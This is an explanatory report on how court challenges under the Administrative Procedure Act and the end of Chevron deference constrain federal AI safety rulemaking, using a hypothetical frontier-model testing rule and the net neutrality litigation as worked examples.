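# Litigation against federal agencies as a limit on binding AI safety rules in the United States

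## How a federal safety rule is made and how a company can overturn it

Federal agencies write much of the detailed law that American businesses must obey. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits what a power plant may emit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission decides what a listed company must tell its investors. An agency can issue binding rules, which have the force of law and can carry penalties, only if Congress has granted it that power in a statute. Lawyers call this grant a delegation. Companies, states and others harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to throw it out, and lawsuits over the most expensive rules are close to routine.

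AI safety rules would go through the same process. Most proposals for testing, licensing or inspecting the most capable AI systems give the work to an agency, so the developers of those systems could sue to have the agency's rules struck down. The risk of losing in court can also limit what an agency attempts in the first place. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, expected agencies facing less deferential courts to be reluctant to adopt controversial readings of their powers.

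An imaginary regulation, the example rule, makes the process easier to follow:

> The Commerce Department requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to pass dangerous-capability testing by an approved evaluator before release.

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, that a chip performs while the model is learning from data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, used the same threshold, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, for requiring developers to report to the government. Dangerous-capability testing means checking whether a model can, for instance, break into computer networks or give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The approved evaluator is an outside organisation that the department has vetted. Models of this size are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose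 systems of their time.

### From statute to enforcement

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how agencies make rules and how courts review them. It grew out of a committee that President Roosevelt had the attorney general appoint in 1939, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, part of a sourcebook from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure. Under the Act, an agency may issue substantive rules and impose sanctions only within the powers that Congress has delegated to it.

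No federal statute in force expressly authorises the example rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026, each with a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, but all three were still proposals. The White House has not claimed such a power either. Section 3(c) of its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bars reading the order's model-testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department would therefore have to base the example rule on an older statute that Congress passed for another purpose, and defend that choice in court.

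Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules through an informal procedure known as notice and comment, and rarely use the formal, trial-like procedure that the APA also provides (Garvey, 2017, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*). To make a safety rule, the department's staff would write a draft and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office. If a rule would have an effect of, say, $100 million on the economy, the agency must also weigh its costs against its benefits. OIRA checks that analysis and whether the rule fits the President's policy (Congressional Research Service, 2014). A safety rule that the President opposes is therefore unlikely to reach a courtroom.

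After that review, the department would publish the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, name the statute it relied on and invite comments from anyone. A developer might object that the number of training operations is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A university might ask whether sharing a model with another laboratory counts as release, and an evaluator might warn that existing tests give unstable results. The department would have to consider the comments and answer the significant ones when it published the final rule. Experienced companies write their comments with a later lawsuit in mind, because a court judges the rule on the record the agency had before it, including the comments.

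The department would publish the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule would normally take effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later for the most costly rules. Once it took effect, the department could investigate developers, fine those who released untested models, or ask a court to stop a release, if the statute also gave it those powers.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* describes the exceptions to the APA's notice requirement. The most important one for a fast-moving danger lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", for instance when the delay would itself do harm. But a judge who sees no emergency can strike the rule down for that reason alone.

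### Guidance, pledges and orders to one company

Much of what the US government does about AI takes forms other than binding rules, such as guidance, in which an agency explains how it understands the law or recommends a practice. In 2023, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department, published an advisory risk-management framework for AI. Because guidance can be issued without public comment, an agency cannot penalise a company for departing from it. If the agency treats its guidance as compulsory, companies can sue, arguing that it has made a binding rule without following the required procedure.

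In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). In December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). On paper the accord is quite close to the example rule, since both have an outsider examine the models. But the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and a signatory that misses a deadline breaks no law. Under the example rule, a developer could not lawfully release a model that failed the tests.

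An order to a single company is binding, but it is not a rule. Agencies also decide individual cases, for instance when they grant a licence or impose a sanction, and lawyers call this adjudication. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Such an order takes effect immediately, with no draft or comment period, but other developers learn little from it about what they must do. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

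Government pressure can also blur the line between binding and voluntary measures. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The distinction still matters in litigation, because a company that goes along with a request has seldom received a decision that it could ask a court to set aside. A binding rule is slow to make, but it gives every regulated company a specific decision to challenge.

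### The grounds of attack

The APA's section on the scope of review, together with the Constitution, gives a challenger four main arguments:

1. Congress never gave the agency the power to make this rule.
2. The agency did not follow the procedure that the law requires.
3. The agency's reasons are poor, because it ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice.
4. The rule, or the statute behind it, breaches the Constitution.

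Challengers usually plead several of these grounds at once, since any one of them can be enough. The grounds differ in what the agency can do after it loses. If the Commerce Department had cut the comment period short, or had never explained why it chose 10^26 operations over some other measure, it could correct the fault and reissue the example rule, though this would take a year or more. If the court held that no statute gave the department power over the release of AI models, better reasons would not save the rule, and only Congress could grant the missing power. Congress may also be unable to fix a constitutional defect. If the court found that compulsory testing before release violated the freedom of speech, a new statute with the same requirement would fail for the same reason.

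A dispute over electric motors shows how a rule's survival can depend on whether the agency had the power to make it. Congress had authorised the Department of Energy to set energy-conservation standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied its standards to motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing, as Bullock recounts, that a motor of more than one horsepower was not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, and upheld the rule under Chevron deference, the doctrine that then required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges in such cases have to decide for themselves what "small" means. The example rule would raise the same sort of question about whatever old statutory phrase the Commerce Department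 relied on, with far more money at stake.

### Who sues, and in which court

Regulated companies bring many of these suits, often through a trade association, which spreads the cost and means that no member has to oppose its regulator alone. States sue as well; West Virginia led the group that defeated the EPA's plan for power-plant emissions in 2022. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court’s Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024), a law firm's briefing for clients, also lists public interest groups and individuals as challengers. Some challengers want stricter rules. The *Chevron* case began when environmental groups challenged an EPA rule as too lenient to polluters. If the Commerce Department set the passing mark in the example rule very low, a safety organisation might try to sue on similar grounds, although it would find it harder than a developer to show that the rule injured it.

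The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Agency Action* (2016) explains that the Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", so a challenger needs a real dispute. Unless a particular statute provides for review, a court will hear a challenge to an agency action only if the action is final and there is no other adequate remedy, according to a legal note from the Congressional Research Service. A developer that disliked the draft of the example rule would therefore have to submit comments and wait for the final rule.

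A company ordinarily files its challenge in a federal district court, the lowest tier, where one judge hears the case. Some regulatory statutes send challenges directly to a court of appeals instead, and many of those go to the D.C. Circuit in Washington, which hears more disputes about agencies than most other courts. For the example rule, the court would depend on the statute that the department invoked. If that statute had no special provision for review, developers could choose among several district courts and would look for a sympathetic one. The losing side can appeal, and a few cases reach the Supreme Court.

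### Why AI is a hard case

Much of this also applies to rules on pesticides or aircraft, but AI has no regulator of its own. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models before and after release, but did not cover other frontier developers. Legal power over AI is spread among agencies that Congress created for other purposes. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) surveyed part of that power, covering the White House, the departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies. It made more than 80 recommendations under existing statutes but did not analyse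 the litigation risk of any, though it called that analysis a necessary step before an agency acts. The government has no full inventory of these powers. The White House asked agencies to list theirs in 2020, but only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have replied in detail.

The statutes are also old. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission would have to apply that phrase to chatbots. Bullock observes that a statute older than the technology will necessarily have many gaps, which agencies used to fill with deference from the courts. He adds that courts deferred most in technical and fast-changing fields, so the end of that deference affected AI regulation more than most other regulation.

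The companies most likely to oppose a rule can afford years of litigation. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in frontier models, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also in the field. For any of them, the delay of a single product could cost far more than the lawyers. Dependence on the government's goodwill does not always deter them either. Anthropic has spent much of 2026 in federal court against the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Still, the leading firms might not sue. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that they may gain from working with the state, since close cooperation lends them legitimacy and helps to keep competitors out, and it quotes an OpenAI executive on the company's plan to press for mandatory evaluations. Even if some of the richest companies accepted the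 example rule, one unwilling developer would be enough to bring a suit, and a smaller company that found the testing costs ruinous would have a strong reason to do so.

The speed of AI development makes these obstacles worse. OIRA may take up to 90 days to review a draft rule and another 90 to review the final text. With 60 days for public comment and 60 more before a costly rule takes effect, the total is 300 days, not counting the time staff need to write the rule and read the comments. Suppose the Commerce Department had sent the example rule to the White House in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and the process had taken all 300 days. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready by June, but the rule would not have taken effect until early 2027. A court could then suspend the rule while it heard the case. Updating the rule would be no quicker, because amending a rule counts as rulemaking under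 the APA. If developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department would have to go through notice and comment again to lower the threshold, and its opponents could sue over the new number.

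## Who decides what a statute means after the end of Chevron deference

A developer suing over the example rule would probably start with the Commerce Department's statute, which the two sides would interpret differently. Until June 2024, Chevron deference gave the department an advantage in such disputes.

### The two steps of Chevron

*Chevron* deference takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. Under the Clean Air Act, companies needed a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of air pollution, but Congress had not made clear whether a source was one piece of equipment or a whole plant. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Court upheld the EPA's reading and set out a test that lower courts soon used routinely.

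At the first step of the Chevron test, a court asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, using ordinary tools of interpretation such as the statute's wording and surrounding provisions. If these gave a clear answer, the court applied it, whatever the agency thought. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court moved to the second step and asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible. If it was, the judges had to accept it even if they would have chosen another.

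The Court justified this by presuming that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute, it wants the agency in charge of that statute to fill it. Later decisions normally required the agency to have reached its reading through notice and comment or a formal hearing, and they denied deference on questions of deep economic and political significance, an exception closely related to the major questions doctrine. Within those limits, an agency could replace one permissible reading with another and receive deference again, so the meaning of a phrase could change with the administration, as happened with net neutrality.

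### The herring case

The case that ended Chevron deference was also about a Commerce Department rule. In 2020 the department's fisheries service required some boats in the Atlantic herring fishery to carry observers, who collect data on the catch, and to pay for them when the government did not. The service estimated that an observer could cost $710 a day and cut a boat owner's annual returns by up to a fifth. Congress had allowed the service to require observers and had named three groups of vessels that must pay for them, but the herring boats were not in any of those groups. Their owners argued that the service therefore could not make them pay, but the D.C. Circuit thought the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the service.

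In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices voted to overrule *Chevron*. Three dissented, though Justice Jackson took no part in one of the two joined cases. The Court had agreed to consider only whether to keep the doctrine, so it sent the dispute back to the lower courts without deciding who should pay for the observers.

Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on section 706 of the APA, under which "the reviewing court shall decide all relevant questions of law". The same section sets lenient standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and its findings of fact, but none for its readings of the law. It also mentions constitutional and statutory provisions together, and courts do not defer to agencies about the Constitution. Roberts concluded that Congress in 1946 had written down the courts' existing practice of deciding legal questions for themselves.

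Roberts also rejected the presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in statutes. He argued that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting, so an unclear phrase is poor evidence of that intent. When no agency is involved, judges facing an unclear statute look for its best reading rather than stopping at a list of permissible ones. Roberts saw no reason to do otherwise when an agency is a party: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." He added that judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be before they should defer. One appeals judge had never needed Chevron's second step, at which courts deferred to reasonable agency readings, while another found most of the statutes before him ambiguous.

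Roberts also complained that Chevron let agencies change their positions as often as they liked, which made the law unstable. The evidence for this instability is weak. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, examined two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under Chevron and found that agencies seldom reversed their readings. But the argument from the APA does not depend on how often agencies changed their positions.

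Justice Elena Kagan answered that argument in her dissent. She wrote that section 706 tells courts neither to defer on legal questions nor to decide them afresh, and that a judge who asks whether the agency's reading is reasonable has still decided a question of law. She pointed to decisions from the years just before the APA, including one in which the Court accepted a labour board's view that newsboys were "employees". The majority replied that those cases applied a term to particular facts. It conceded that section 706 does not expressly require courts to decide every legal question afresh, and relied on the older tradition to fill that gap, so the two sides are closer on the text alone than the six votes for the majority suggest.

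### Justice Kagan's question about AI

Kagan had already made her main objection at the oral argument in January 2024, using AI as her example. In the transcript, the Supreme Court's *Relentless, Inc., et al. v. Department of Commerce, et al* (2024), she asked Roman Martinez, who represented one group of boat owners, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI statute giving many powers to a new agency or to existing ones. The statute would contain gaps that Congress had not noticed or could not fill, since Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" where AI is concerned. She asked whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill those gaps when ordinary legal interpretation could not resolve them.

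She thought Congress would clearly choose people who know about AI, can gather facts and consult the public, and work for an elected President. She said of judges, including herself, "We don't even know what the questions are about AI."

Martinez replied that Congress would want judges to decide questions of law, not policy, on AI as on everything else. He said Congress could leave some policy choices to an agency, but courts had to interpret the statute. He admitted that AI was a "trickier example" than fishing, and asked whether anyone really believed that Congress had meant the fisheries service to decide who pays for observers. When Justice Gorsuch later asked whether the argument required judges to make policy about AI, Martinez said it did not.

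Kagan last asked whether Congress could pass a law restoring Chevron for whatever gaps remained. Martinez thought it could not, because interpreting the law is part of the judicial power, which Congress cannot give to anyone else. The majority relied on the APA alone and did not decide the question, but Justice Thomas wrote separately that Chevron deference also violated the Constitution. A clause in an AI statute that ordered courts to defer on every ambiguity would therefore likely be challenged in court.

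Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court majority that judges can decide technical cases because the parties, outside experts and the agency itself explain the subject to them, and that courts managed technical statutes before 1984. In her dissent, Kagan gave examples of questions she thought agencies were better placed to answer, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological products, and how different one population of squirrels must be from another to be "distinct". She did not know many judges who would feel confident about the protein question, whereas the Food and Drug Administration has scientists who could work out a sensible answer. A court could muddle through the squirrel question, she wrote, but the Fish and Wildlife Service would do the job better. She named the development of AI among the fields in which she expected courts to take a commanding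 role.

Kagan's argument is more convincing on these examples, because a dictionary cannot settle how distinct a squirrel population must be. Roberts's argument is stronger when the unclear words concern the reach of an agency's own power. A department that wants to test AI models has an interest in finding that its statute allows it to, and under Chevron its reading would often have prevailed. Kagan replied that courts still enforced limits, since no agency could adopt an unreasonable reading.

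Kagan's hypothetical also assumes that Congress has recently passed an AI statute, but agencies now have only older ones. Her dissent does cover questions that arise decades after a statute passes. Still, it is harder to believe that legislators in 1938 wanted the Federal Trade Commission to decide what their words mean for a chatbot than to believe the same of a Congress that had just debated AI.

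### What agencies keep

After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to agencies on facts. If the Commerce Department found, on good evidence, that models trained with more than 10^26 operations can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a judge would not hold a new inquiry into the biology.

Courts can also still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), though they remain free to reject it. The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. A reading is especially useful to a court if it dates from the time of the statute and has not changed since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. A new claim that an old law covers AI would do badly on age and consistency but might do better on expertise, for instance if the meaning of a term depended on how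 a model's abilities grow with training.

The Court also left in place earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, including *Chevron* itself and presumably the ruling on small electric motors. Ryan Mulvey, whose name is on the fishermen's brief, points out in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that Roberts did not explain whether this protection covers only the rule that a court upheld or also the legal reading behind it. It is also unclear whether appeals court decisions qualify. As Kagan noted, an agency reading that nobody challenged in court has no such protection.

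Courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation, and the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) lists appeals decisions that have confirmed this since 2024. This deference could matter a good deal for AI. If the example rule were valid but did not state whether sharing a model with another laboratory counts as "release", courts might defer to the Commerce Department's answer, though they would not defer to its reading of the statute.

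The most important survivor is the power of Congress to leave a choice to an agency on purpose. The Supreme Court majority described three kinds of wording that do this:

- **An express power to define a term.** Nuclear companies, for example, must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.
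- **A power to "fill up the details" of a scheme.** The phrase comes from a Supreme Court decision of 1825.
- **A flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".** The EPA must regulate certain power-plant emissions if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

With such wording, the best reading of the statute is that the agency may choose. The court then determines the limits of that choice and checks that the agency gave proper reasons within them. Martinez gave an example at the argument. If Congress lets an agency pick red, blue or green, the agency chooses among them, but the court decides whether pink counts as red. The limits can be tight. In 2015 the Court held that the EPA could not find it "appropriate" to regulate power plants without considering the cost.

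Kagan predicted that sorting statutes in this way would cause plenty of litigation. She recalled that Justice Scalia had supported Chevron early on because it replaced a separate inquiry into each statute with a single presumption.

### How much the change has altered results

The practical effect of ending Chevron deference depends on how often deference decided cases. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker 2017), the main evidence from the Chevron years, covers 1,558 agency interpretations that the federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. When judges applied Chevron, the agency won 77.4% of the time, nearly 25 percentage points more often than when they did not.

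The end of Chevron will probably cause agencies to lose fewer than one extra case in every four, though these figures don't show how many fewer. Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* describes a comparison between cases in which judges decided to apply Chevron and cases in which they decided not to. A judge who already found the agency's reading sensible may have been readier to call the statute ambiguous and defer.

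Deference could also change a result only if a court reached the second step of Chevron. *The Justice Department's Two Faces on the Chevron Two-Step* cites a later review in which Isaiah McKinney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined three years of appeals decisions. Courts applied the Chevron steps in 84.5% of cases and reached the second step in 59.2% of those, or about half of the total.

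Lower courts took up *Loper Bright* quickly. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counted more than 400 citations in the first six months. The most detailed tally of outcomes so far is *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (June 2026), by the Center for Progressive Reform, which advocates stronger regulation. It covers 91 cases from the 14 months after the decision and counts a case as a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason.

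| How the court resolved the dispute | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron-era ruling applied | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

The overall rate of 57% is well below the 70% or more that studies found under Chevron, and close to the 56% that Barnett and Walker found for cases under *Skidmore*. But the sample is small, and it includes disputes over phrases such as "crime of child abuse", which have little in common with technical regulation. Agencies may also have defended different kinds of interpretations in these months than they did a decade earlier.

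Several observers think people have exaggerated the change. Even the Center for Progressive Reform describes an emerging consensus that the effects on outcomes have been muted. A Justice Department lawyer said in January 2026 that the appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes even after *Loper Bright* (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The government has a reason to say this because it is the defendant in these suits. But the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, so *Loper Bright* changed little for the few cases that reach that court.

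Mulvey, by contrast, thinks the fall from about 70% to 57% in the same count is what the decision was supposed to achieve, because Chevron had encouraged agencies to go beyond their statutes. He rejects the idea that judges must first ask whether a statute is ambiguous, and he expects *Skidmore* to have little influence. The count gives some support to his view of *Skidmore*, since courts used it in only 15 of the 49 cases in which they looked for the best reading themselves, and agencies won 8 of those 15, about the same share as in the rest.

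Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in the discretion row, which makes it the most important row for anyone drafting an AI statute. Part of that success comes from how the category is defined, because once a court finds that Congress left the choice to the agency, it has already decided most of the case. Mulvey concedes that determined judges could stretch such findings to bring back something like Chevron. Other judges could refuse to make them. The Center for Progressive Reform found several terms that courts might have read as leaving a choice to the agency but did not.

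### Two phrases in an imaginary AI statute

Suppose Congress passes a short law: "The Secretary of Commerce may require testing of any frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk to public safety." The law defines neither "frontier model" nor "unreasonable risk". The Commerce Department then issues the example rule, with its threshold of 10^26 operations. Three years later, when the leading laboratories use a hundred times that much computing power, a company trains a mediocre chatbot that slightly exceeds the threshold, and it sues.

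The challenger's best argument is that the frontier moves, so a model far behind the leaders is not a frontier model, however many operations were used to train it. The department would reply that Congress was worried about models large enough to have dangerous abilities, and that the number of training operations is the only measure available before a model is tested.

Before 2024 the department would probably have won under Chevron. At the first step, the court would have found that Congress had not stated whether the frontier was a fixed level or a moving one, or how to measure it. At the second step, the court would have asked whether a limit on training operations was a reasonable way to define the frontier. Such a limit is easy to check and is somewhat related to what a model can do. The department could later have redefined a frontier model as one of the ten most capable on the market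 and received deference again.

Now the court would have to decide what "frontier model" means. It would look at dictionaries, the rest of the statute and how the industry used the phrase when Congress passed the law. It might well conclude that Congress meant the most capable models of their time. The threshold would then be unlawful as applied to the mediocre chatbot, however carefully the department had chosen it. The department's technical studies could earn respect under *Skidmore*, but they would mostly help show that operations track ability, not whether the meaning of "frontier" changes as models improve. The court might instead accept the department's reading as the best one, but the department could not know this before it had spent a year or more writing the rule. If it lost in the Supreme Court, only Congress could change the meaning.

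"Unreasonable risk" would probably fare better in court. It is close to the flexible words on the Supreme Court's list, so a court could find that Congress had left the department to judge how much risk is too much. The department could then decide whether a model that gives useful weapons advice in one attempt out of fifty is safe enough to release, as long as it explained its decision.

The court would still set the limits of the phrase. It would decide, for instance, whether a risk to "public safety" includes job losses or only physical harm. Following the 2015 ruling on power plants, it might also hold that the department cannot call a risk unreasonable without considering the cost of removing it.

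Some disputes would fall in between. At the oral argument, Justice Barrett suggested that defining a legal category might be a question for the court, while deciding whether a particular product belongs in it might be a question for the agency. Martinez largely agreed, but he wanted courts to decide any legal part of the second question. *Loper Bright* did not draw that line clearly, and Mulvey accepts that it is uncertain how much deference courts owe agencies on such mixed questions. A company could therefore argue that the department's decision about its model was really an interpretation of the statute, and ask the judge to decide the question afresh.

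The department's power is safer under "unreasonable" than under "frontier model", even though "unreasonable" is vaguer, because judges read "unreasonable" as leaving room for the department's judgement and "frontier model" as a term whose meaning the court must find. Congress could remove much of the difference by adding "as defined by the Secretary" after "frontier model". The company could still argue that the department had explained its choice of 10^26 badly, or that the definition went beyond any possible meaning of the words, but the department would choose between a fixed threshold and a moving one.

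## Net neutrality and the cost of resting a rule on a disputed reading

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms, without blocking or slowing some websites or selling others faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and cable companies, tried four times between 2008 and 2024 to hold providers to it. Congress never passed a net neutrality law, so the FCC's power depended on how it read two definitions in a 1996 statute. Under Chevron deference, the same appeals court upheld opposite readings of those definitions just over three years apart.

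### Two definitions with opposite consequences

Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a company provides a "telecommunications service" if it offers the public, for a fee, to transmit information of the user's choosing without changing it. An ordinary telephone call is the standard example. A company provides an "information service" if it offers a way to do something with information, such as storing or retrieving it, through telecommunications. Voicemail is an example.

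Telecommunications services fall under Title II of the Communications Act, and their providers are common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Information services fall under Title I, which gives the FCC hardly any power to make rules for them. Broadband has features of both. A provider carries data to and from websites that the customer picks, much as a telephone company carries voices, but it also looks up the addresses of websites and stores copies of popular pages nearby so that they load faster. If those extra functions make broadband an information service, the FCC can do little to regulate it.

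### From Brand X to the Sixth Circuit

In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, so cable companies did not have to share their lines with competitors. Brand X, a small internet provider that wanted to use those lines, sued. A federal appeals court sided with Brand X because it had already held that cable broadband included a telecommunications service. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, in *Brand X* (2005). The majority found it unclear whether a company that sells internet access also "offers" the transmission inside it, so the FCC's reading was permissible. It also held that an earlier court ruling binds an agency only if the court found the statute unambiguous. Justice Scalia, dissenting, argued that cable companies do offer transmission, just as a pizzeria that brings pizzas to the door offers delivery.

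The FCC then tried to impose net neutrality on a service it had just placed in the lightly regulated class. In 2008 it ruled against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with its customers' file-sharing traffic. The FCC relied on its "ancillary" power to take steps reasonably necessary to carry out duties Congress has given it elsewhere in the Act. In *Comcast* (2010) the D.C. Circuit threw out the order because the FCC had not tied it to any such duty. The agency had mostly cited statements of congressional policy, which the court held do not delegate power.

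Later in 2010 the FCC issued general rules that banned blocking and unreasonable discrimination and required providers to disclose how they manage traffic. It relied on section 706 of the 1996 Act, under which the FCC "shall encourage" the spread of advanced networks. The FCC had originally read section 706 as only an exhortation, as Spiwak recounts in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, but now it claimed that the section gave it regulatory power. In *Verizon* (2014) the D.C. Circuit accepted the new reading as reasonable under Chevron but struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination, leaving only the disclosure rules. The Act forbids the FCC to treat a company as a common carrier unless it provides a telecommunications service, and a company required to carry everyone's traffic without discrimination is a common carrier.

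The FCC's only remaining option was to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service, which it did in 2015, issuing stricter rules under Title II. In *US Telecom* (2016) the D.C. Circuit upheld all of the rules by two votes to one. The Supreme Court had found in *Brand X* that the statutory definition was ambiguous, so the FCC could change broadband's classification if it gave good reasons. The FCC had argued that customers now saw their provider mainly as a route to other companies' websites and email, and the court accepted this.

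After President Trump's first election, a new FCC majority voted in December 2017 to classify broadband as an information service again and drop most of the rules. In *Mozilla* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld that change, again under Chevron and *Brand X*, because the address look-up and the stored copies made "information service" a reasonable label. It struck down only the order's ban on states making their own net neutrality rules.

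In April 2024 the FCC's Democratic majority reclassified broadband again. *Loper Bright* followed two months later. Providers had sued in several courts of appeals, and a lottery sent the case to the Sixth Circuit, which suspended the rules in August 2024 and set them aside on 2 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the court held that the FCC must treat broadband as an information service and reached a similar conclusion about mobile broadband.

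The Sixth Circuit first decided that *Brand X* did not bind it (Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*). *Loper Bright* protected earlier rulings, but the judges read that protection as covering the FCC's 2002 order, which *Brand X* had upheld, and not a new order. They then interpreted the definitions themselves. They reasoned that a provider gives its customers the capability to retrieve information stored on other people's computers, and that this is enough for an information service even if the provider stores none of it.

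An obvious objection is that callers can also retrieve a recorded weather forecast by telephone, and nobody doubts that telephone companies provide a telecommunications service. The judges answered that a telephone company only transmits what a speaker says. Reasonable lawyers still disagree about whether that distinction holds. The FCC could win in 2016 without settling the disagreement, but in 2025 it had to persuade the judges that its reading was the best.

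The government did not continue to defend the 2024 rules in court. Brendan Carr, who had voted against them, became chairman of the FCC within weeks of the decision. In August 2025 the advocacy groups that had helped defend the rules decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

### Instability under deference, rigidity without it

The FCC classified broadband four times between 2002 and 2024, and from 2015 onwards each new classification followed a change of President. A federal ban on blocking was in force for about five years, from late 2011 to early 2014 and from mid-2015 to mid-2018. The 2024 rules never took effect. The Sixth Circuit set them aside and wrote that it could now end the FCC's "vacillations" (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules*, 2025).

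Net neutrality is an extreme case, though. Such reversals were rare in Bressman and Stack's sample, and most agency definitions do not divide the two parties or decide whether an entire industry is closely regulated. An AI safety rule could well do both. If a rule on model testing depended on whether an old statutory word covers AI models, and the parties disagreed about testing, each administration would have had a reason to redefine the word and could have done so under Chevron.

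*Loper Bright* removes most of that freedom, since a court that has found the best reading of a statute will not accept a different one from the next administration. It is less clear how firmly this fixes the meaning of the 1996 Act, because the Sixth Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. A future FCC could reclassify broadband again and hope that the lottery sent the lawsuits to a more sympathetic court. But providers would certainly file in the Sixth Circuit to improve their own odds, and few officials would spend a year or two writing rules knowing the case might return there. Only the Supreme Court or Congress could settle the question nationwide. Spiwak notes that the Sixth Circuit also never decided whether Section 706 gives the FCC a power of its own.

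A fixed reading can also protect an agency's power to regulate. Suppose a court upheld the example rule, holding that the best reading of some older statute allows the Commerce Department to require testing before an AI model's release. A later administration could not reinterpret the statute to deny that power, as it could have under Chevron. It could still repeal the rule through notice and comment, because the statute would allow the department to require testing without obliging it to.

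A loss in court would do more lasting damage, because later administrations could not rely on the department's reading either, however dangerous models had become by then. The FCC's officials took that risk with Title II in 2024, and their successors may be bound by the result until Congress changes the Act. An agency that doubts its reading may do better to keep the rule narrow or wait for a clearer statute than to invite a ruling on the full extent of its power.

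### Why California kept its own rule

In September 2018, a few months after the federal rules lapsed, California passed its own net neutrality law. It banned blocking, throttling and paid fast lanes, and restricted some deals in which a provider exempts favoured services from a customer's data limit. The Justice Department sued within hours, and the providers' trade associations followed.

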